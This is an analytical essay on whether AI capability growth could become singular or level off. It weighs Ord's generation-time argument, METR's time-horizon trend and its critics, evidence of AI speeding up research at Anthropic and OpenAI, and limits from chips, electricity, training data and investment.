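Whether growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in a finite time, depends little on how much each round adds. If the rounds kept halving in length, capability would become infinite at 24 months even if each round added just one unit. But capability would still be finite at any given date if no round could be shorter than a month, even if each round squared it.

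Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly. Improving a model's basic training takes months, and a successor to today's best chip-making technology could take decades. He therefore expects, by default, that growth will be faster than exponential for a while but never reach a singularity.

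A company can also set a minimum length for its own rounds. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. In the example above, two-week rounds would still allow 26 doublings a year, or 67 million-fold growth, while 90-day rounds would allow only four, or 16-fold. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that it follows its rule, and the rule exempts safety research, which can be hard to separate from other work.

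### Can measurements show which kind of growth is under way?

Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every level of capability, including levels that AI hasn't reached. Ord concludes that no measurement over a finite period can settle it. Suppose capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability would be finite at every date, though an observer who saw only the first three months might expect it to become infinite at some point.

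Small errors in r matter too. With the same starting pace as in the first table, a tenfold gain takes 7 years if r is 0.95 and 6.2 years if r is 1.05. Measures of AI capability are so rough that it would be hard to tell these two cases apart. Yet only with the higher value would capability ever reach infinity, which would happen after 57 years.

Ord still counts an r above 1, measured over some range, as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, because growth can become singular only if those times shrink.

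The distinction matters little for whether AI will pass the human level, because every kind of growth in the first table eventually passes any given level. AI progress could also become dangerously fast even if its growth curve kept the same shape, for instance if AI made all research ten times as fast.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion in four phases, numbered from zero:

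0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
1. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. AI does all the research, but generation times can't fall much further. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

This trajectory assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, capability would grow in a straight line during phase 2.

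The leading laboratories seem to be in phase 1. The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup is 1.9 times.

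METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from using AI in research. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted.

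There are several reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

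Anthropic staff give much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. But if research labour really had grown 12-fold while progress only doubled, and nothing other than labour limited research, λ in Jones's equation would be about 0.28. With a λ that low, growth would be singular only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose very slowly.

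OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows the same gap between activity and progress. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, though they had more computing power. But people still set the priorities, and in the previous six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures of activity.

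Even AI companies find it hard to tell when AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November 2026 it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected of future models, and had said a day earlier that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July.

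The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that finding.

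We would expect the pace to double early in phase 1, but we can't tell from that doubling how far the phase will go. Handing research tasks from people to AI can speed up progress even if r is below 1. Once AI did all the work, no tasks would be left to hand over, and progress would slow down unless the returns to research were high enough. To estimate those returns, researchers would need to measure how much the pace changes over several further doublings of capability, with computing power held fixed.

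### Where would growth level off?

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game if it started from a hopeless position, and could not predict chaotic systems such as the weather far ahead. A lower ceiling is the limit of what intelligence can do with the available resources. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and spreading to others would be slow.

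The type of technology used sets two more limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, may be far worse than the best program that could run on the same chips. Training data could also contain too little of the information that people rarely write down, such as how to do skilled physical work. The first self-improving systems might also have flaws that they can't overcome, which would stop growth before it reached any of the other limits.

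Intelligence explosions might therefore end at very different levels, most of them probably not near the human level. Neural networks running on silicon chips already surpass the best people in several fields, so neither technology limits machines to human ability in those fields. Missing data and early flaws are more likely to stop AI near the human level in some kinds of work. All six limits are built in, except perhaps a shortage of resources or data, which could also come from outside.

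A ceiling can be impossible to see in advance. The simplest equation with one is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The first term produces exponential growth. The second, a damping term, grows faster than the first and cancels it when A reaches the ceiling K. The damping term is always A ÷ K times the growth term, so it has almost no effect while A is much smaller than K.

Suppose that capability starts at 1, would double every year without damping, and has a ceiling of one million.

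| Year | Without damping | With damping | Share of growth cancelled by damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 512,000 | 51% |
| 25 | 34 million | 971,000 | 97% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 999,000 | 99.9% |

After ten years, capability has risen a thousandfold and the two columns differ by one part in a thousand. After twenty years, damping cancels about half of the growth.

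Growth that is faster than exponential can also level off. Any damping term that starts near zero will stop the growth if it later catches up with the growth term. Damping might come from running out of possible improvements, or from the difficulty of managing an ever larger and more complicated system. In the second case, growth could stop while much better designs were still possible.

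## Can the AI trend be assumed to continue?

Many forecasters extend the past trend rather than try to calculate a ceiling, because a ceiling can stay hidden until growth is close to it. For AI, they most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

### How METR measures the trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, and timed skilled professionals doing them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results:

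p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If b is 1, the model completes two-thirds of tasks half as long as its horizon and one-third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

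The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR (2026) published new estimates in January from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 6.5 months, but since 2023 it had been only about 4.3 months. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

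Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. If the faster pace continued, in about ten months public models would reach tasks that take a working month, and in under two years they would reach tasks that take a working year.

### What the measure leaves out

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are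 tenfold gains.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, and the best models reached about an hour two years later. Most of the growth in those two years was in the easy range, so it was less impressive than METR's plot suggests. But the leading models' horizons have been well above 30 minutes since then, so this flaw can't explain the later growth. Nguyen and Fithian themselves say they do not challenge the exponential trend.

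The measurements are also rough. METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used experts' estimates instead. It also had too few tasks that the best models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable until it had harder tasks.

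In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. By METR's formula, a model with b equal to 1 has an 80 per cent horizon a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon. Claude Mythos Preview, the leading model that spring, roughly fits this, with an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and a 50 per cent horizon of about 16. Its 99 per cent horizon would be about ten minutes if the formula held that far, though METR has too few very short tasks to check. Marcus is right that this is a long way from reliable work. But if b stays the same, horizons at every success rate double equally fast, so a stricter standard would delay when AI reaches a given horizon without changing the trend. METR has found very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent.

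A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data on how companies use AI internally to estimate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the METR trend implied.

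OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging for longer tasks. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete 23 per cent of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with Naam's finding if agents are improving faster at completing hard tasks some of the time than at completing easy ones reliably.

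Less is known about work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But it has no doubling time for work of this kind, and one of its researchers, Matt Putz, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

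### The Wharton S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data did not support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point, then slows down. The best fit put this point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

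They concluded that AI capabilities might plausibly level off soon, but accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible too. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and did not present their own conclusion as a rigorous forecast.

The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But the comparison wasn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10 per cent error counted equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so a 10 per cent error for a model with a horizon of 150 minutes counted 225 times as much as a 50 per cent error for a model with a horizon of two minutes. A few recent models therefore largely determined the shape of the S-curve. The S-curve also had three adjustable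 numbers, one more than the exponential, and Ge and colleagues judged it on the same data they had used to fit it.

Even a fairer method can't locate a distant ceiling from the early part of an S-curve. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 10 minutes, and its successor a year later has one of 20. Three evenly spaced readings determine a logistic curve, so a third reading a year after that would determine the fitted ceiling.

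| Third reading (minutes) | Ceiling of the fitted curve (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 41 | none (growth is faster than exponential) |
| 40 | none (growth is exponential) |
| 39 | 400 |
| 38 | 200 |
| 36 | 100 |

A reading of 38 instead of 39 halves the ceiling, and a reading of 40 removes it. Real time horizons are uncertain by far more than 2.5%. METR says it does not fit a logistic curve because small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

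Ge and colleagues knew that data alone could not settle the matter, so they also proposed a mechanism. In their second model, an AI system's capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and reasoning. In reasoning, companies train a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Each technology follows its own S-curve, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for the basic models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning arrived just as progress in the basic models was slowing, and the combination looked like a single exponential.

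If capability is the product of three technologies that each double in quality every year, it rises eightfold a year. Once one of them levels off, capability rises only fourfold a year. It rises twofold once two have levelled off, and stops rising once all three have. Exponential growth can continue only if new technologies replace those that have levelled off.

Later models soon contradicted the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so it can at most double after that. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the S-curve's ceiling had to be below about five hours. The table compares this ceiling with the horizons METR measured and with two exponentials that start from GPT-5 in August 2025. One uses the doubling time from the 2025 paper, and the other uses METR's estimate for the period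 since 2023, which it published shortly before the Wharton study.

| Date of METR's result | Best model shown | Measured horizon (hours) | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 | 5.6 | 9.7 |
| November 2026 | Best public models (new tasks) | up to 27 | 10 | 26 |

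METR published the first of these results seven weeks before the date on the Wharton preprint and the second 11 days after it. The second result was more than twice the S-curve's highest possible ceiling. The slower exponential was also far too low. The faster one was too low for most of the period but close at the end. That agreement may be partly luck, because METR changed its tasks during the period.

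A METR researcher who extended the trend early in 2026 did reasonably well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the researcher's central forecast for the end of the year as 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. The result for Opus 4.6 came so soon afterwards that the researcher decided the forecast had been too low. Nine months later, METR's figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

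Ge and colleagues' second model has not failed so clearly. It predicted that growth from reasoning would start to slow in June 2026. METR's November results show no slowdown, but five months is a short test. Even if reasoning levels off later than they predicted, they may still be right that something new will have to take over when it does.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later results, which is a better test than how well they fit data already seen. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of each record, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the process. A curve that fits the past too closely usually predicts badly, because it has partly fitted the noise.

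Epoch AI applied the test to four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, progress had sped up since 2023. The best predictions came from fitting two straight lines, one to reasoning models and one to the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

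WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies now train for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in other areas.

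None of the eight curves was an S-curve, so the test was better at distinguishing steady from accelerating progress than at detecting a ceiling. One curve allowed a single change of pace in either direction, but it was not the best predictor. The results are good evidence that AI was not already levelling off in 2025, but they can't show how long the faster pace will last.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that horizons would keep growing about tenfold a year for a while, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, used a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for this training can increase the amount tenfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, another tenfold increase requires buying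 more chips. The pace was still about tenfold a year in November 2026. The forecast could still be right, and people can check its reasoning before any slowdown by looking at how companies use their computing power.

### Lindy's law

If we don't understand what drives a trend, its age may still be some guide to how long it will last. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points out that it need not flatten just when someone is analysing it. For trends we know nothing else about, he recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that a process will typically continue for about as long as it already has.

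His example is a geyser. If a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because a visitor would have to arrive just as an extremely long wait was ending. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, when it is *a* years old. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The trend will last at least *b* more years only if that share is at most *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so

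chance of lasting at least *b* more years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that it ends sooner. The trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

These figures depend heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of lasting until |
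|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes a research field, 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 2096 |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 54% | early 2028 |

The last row fits Alexander's wording best, because he says the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that this happened when reasoning models arrived. That change was an acceleration, so the 54 per cent is the chance of another change in either direction, and we can't use Lindy's law to predict whether the next one will be a slowdown.

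The formula also assumes that we come across the trend at a random moment. But people pay most attention to a trend when it has become dramatic, which might be late in its life. Lindy's law also applies only when we know nothing else. A man of 90 should not expect to reach 180, because we know how long people live. Forecasters know a good deal about AI, including how much companies plan to spend on data centres and how quickly they can build them. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers the law as a default for people who don't trust any of the detailed models. It is useful mainly against overconfidence, because it gives someone with no special knowledge little reason to be sure that the trend will end within a year or last another twenty.

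### Trends that lasted and trends that ended

Alexander supports his argument with cases where experts predicted a levelling-off too soon. The International Energy Agency repeatedly forecast that the amount of solar power installed each year would stop growing, but it rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to well over 300 in 2023. The United Nations kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they continued to fall.

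It's just as easy to find trends that ended. In April 1939 a German aircraft set a speed record of 755 kilometres per hour. In July 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane reached about 3,530. If the record had kept growing at the average rate of those 37 years, it would now be about 28,000 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit. But the 1976 record for jet aircraft still stands.

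The earlier growth came from a series of technologies, much like the series in Ge and colleagues' second model. Propellers gave way to jet engines, which designers improved until they approached their limits. Faster flight was physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown at more than 7,200 kilometres per hour in 1967, and no disaster prevented it. Once jet engines had matured, the trend ended because faster jets would have been very expensive and governments had less use for them after satellites could take photographs and missiles could carry bombs.

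World population is an even better example, because the trend was so much older. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (13 November 2026), the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity.

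| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Nobody had expected the population to become infinite on the day the formula predicted, and when that day came, there were about 8.3 billion people. In 1980, twenty years after the paper appeared, the real population was above the curve, and an observer might have called the forecast too cautious. But the trend had already broken, because the percentage growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and was falling, while under the formula it should have kept rising. Watching the doubling time is therefore a better way to get early warning of a slowdown in AI than checking whether the latest model is above or below an old forecast.

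Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, from about five each in the 1960s to a little over two today. This happened as more children survived, more girls went to school, and contraception became widely available. It was not a catastrophe, and it is hard to call it an outside force on population growth, because births are part of that growth. Nobody could have predicted the change from past population figures, because it came from choices that most earlier parents had neither the means nor the same reasons to make.

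Lindy's law gives a trend two thousand years old only a 0.5 per cent chance of ending within the next ten years, but this one did. A single failure can't refute a rule about probabilities, especially when the case is famous because the forecast failed. Alexander's examples have the same weakness, since he chose them because forecasts of a levelling-off had failed. To learn how often trends continue, someone would have to list trends without knowing how they turned out, then count how many continued.

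### Who bears the burden of proof?

Alexander thinks the burden is on anyone who claims AI will never reach some worrying level. They should either present a model of AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong, or explain why they don't expect the trend to last about as long as it already has. He is right to ask this of someone who predicts an early end to the trend. All exponentials flatten eventually, but that is as consistent with a ceiling next month as with one a million times higher, so it can't support a claim that AI will stop at any particular level. The forecast based on reinforcement learning's share of computing power meets his standard because it gives a cause and a date.

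Predicting that the AI trend will continue requires evidence, just as predicting that it will stop does, and the further ahead the prediction, the more evidence it needs. A trend in AI has no momentum of its own, so extending it means assuming that its causes will last. That is a fairly safe assumption over a few months, because companies have already ordered the chips and are training the next models. Similarly, an engineer can treat gravity as constant when calculating the path of a thrown ball, because the ball doesn't go far enough for the error to matter.

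The trend can't be assumed to continue over longer periods. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would exceed the age of the universe in less than 13 years. Long before that, the measure would become meaningless because nobody could time a person doing the tasks. We can't tell from the curve when, between next year and 13 years from now, the growth will slow.

How much a forecaster has to prove also depends on the level of ability being forecast. For AI to soon handle software tasks that take a person a working month, task length has to double fewer than three more times, and given what has happened since 2025, sceptics should explain why it won't. Forecasting the same level of ability in work that depends on judgement requires separate evidence, because METR's trend doesn't cover that work. Anyone who claims that intelligence must keep growing unless something catastrophic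 stops it has to explain why AI could not end up like jet aircraft, which stopped getting faster because nobody would pay for faster ones.

Alexander's alternative to Lindy's law, a model of what drives the trend, is therefore the better test for both sides. Even the cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is disputed. METR mainly credits AI, but according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the trend will last only as long as companies can keep increasing what they spend.

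## Could shortages or human decisions stop AI progress?

Much of AI's recent progress has come from companies buying more chips and electricity every year. If they run short of anything they need, progress will slow. A shortage could end progress only if it lasted and nobody found a way to do more with what was left. People could also decide to stop developing AI.

### Chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers worldwide had sold AI chips with as much computing power as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used model. Epoch AI found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

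The leading AI companies have grown faster than that. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outpace the industry because together they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the chips in operation. But if two companies with a 20 per cent share keep quadrupling their computing power each year while the total triples, their share will reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. From then on they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry.

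Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even though each dollar buys more computing power over time. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, seven doublings would take it to $128 trillion, about as much as the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI thinks this pace could continue only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

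Growth in computing power will therefore probably slow around the end of the decade, but it won't stop. Suppose the world's stock of computing power tripled this year, from 50 units to 150. If spending then stayed flat, and a dollar bought 30 per cent more computing each year, the stock would reach 280, 449 and 669 units over the next three years. Its annual growth rate would fall from 200 per cent to 87, 60 and 49 per cent.

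At the moment, the limit is how much factories can make. An AI chip needs a processor, fast memory and advanced packaging to join the two. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processors. When packaging expanded, the designers could buy processor capacity that would otherwise have gone into phones and other products. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the main shortage has since moved to the factories that make processors and memory.

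TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips and can't keep up with orders. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, joked to customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. (Wafers are the silicon discs that factories cut into chips.) Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) says the company has nearly 20 factory projects under way and will more than double its capacity for its newest chips in 2027. The Taiwanese news report *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*, from UDN, says the bank JPMorgan expects TSMC to add capacity at two to three times its usual rate in 2027 and 2028.

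New factories take years to build. Developers of early language models could rent the chips they needed, but now someone has to start building factories long before anyone knows how good the next model will be. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these longer waits will slow investment.

### What slower growth in computing would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a slowdown would delay the growth of METR's time horizon. In their model, better algorithms come from running experiments, and experiments need chips. More computing power therefore helps twice, by allowing larger training runs and by improving the algorithms:

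growth rate of time horizon = γ(1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of computing power

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when the computing power used for training rises by 1 per cent. In Jones's equation for research, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

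To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family had nearly the same algorithms, so differences in performance came mainly from computing power. On logarithmic scales, the results lay close to a straight line, as they would if γ were constant, though they levelled off somewhat at the top.

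The team then applied the rule to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that forecast, AI would reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implied. It would reach 80 per cent seven years later than the old trend implied.

These dates already look too late. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6, although the growth rate of computing power did not double, so something else must have helped, such as better training methods or AI's own work on research. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Even if progress stays in proportion to computing growth from now on, as they assume, a fall in that growth from fourfold to twofold a year would only lengthen the doubling time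 to about seven months, the pace of 2019 to 2025.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 in 2030. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave an earlier projection of 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The world can produce that much, but getting it to the right places soon enough is difficult.

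Developers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than local grids can supply. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some companies avoid waiting for the grid by burning gas on site. The IEA calculates that, to keep the supply reliable, they have to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than they need. They also have to wait for turbines, because orders rose 70 per cent in 2025.

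More efficient chips make up for part of the shortage. The energy efficiency of the leading AI chips has improved by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. The IEA expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If efficiency kept improving at 40 per cent a year, that electricity would power about 16 times as much computing, or growth of about 74 per cent a year. That is still fast, but well below the recent yearly tripling of computing.

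It is hard to predict which shortage will come first. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips, but two years later SemiAnalysis found the reverse. Epoch AI also judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by 2030. That is about 50 times what one large data centre in Abilene, Texas, could manage in 2026, according to figures in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*.

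### Training data

People don't write enough text to keep up with the growing amount needed to train language models. Training takes roughly six operations per adjustable value in the model for each word or word fragment it reads. To get the best results from more computing power, developers usually increase both the model's size and the amount of text. A hundred times as much computing power therefore calls for a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much text. The computing power used for training has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so the need for text roughly doubles every year.

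A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that training text may already be somewhat scarce for models trained with 2026's computing power, and will probably be very scarce by 2028 to 2030. Developers can train on the same text several times, though each repetition helps less. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers.

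If a blockade or a war stopped AI progress, intelligence might still be the kind of thing that grows unless something stops it. That defence is weaker if AI levelled off because it had used up human writing, since the limit would be built into one training method and not imposed from outside. Progress in 2026 makes such a plateau unlikely in mathematics, but the shortage could last much longer in subjects that depend on experience people rarely write down.

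### Money

AI spending is now too large for even the richest companies to fund from income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that five technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, were on course in the third quarter of 2026 to invest more than their businesses brought in. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects the world to invest another $4 trillion in data centres and the equipment they need by 2030.

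Technology companies therefore need money from lenders and investors. As the IEA points out, this makes the pace of building depend on market sentiment and on the returns investors expect from AI. Some of the finance is also circular. For example, a chipmaker may invest in an AI company that then buys its chips. If one company in the circle gets into financial trouble, the others may lose both an investment and a customer.

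A crash in AI investment could slow progress quickly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut spending if their investments don't produce enough revenue. The computing power used to train AI has grown about fivefold a year, and without that growth, progress would depend more on better algorithms. The report also notes that companies need ever larger investments to keep capabilities improving at the same rate. A crash could therefore result partly from diminishing returns, even if a rise in interest rates set it off.

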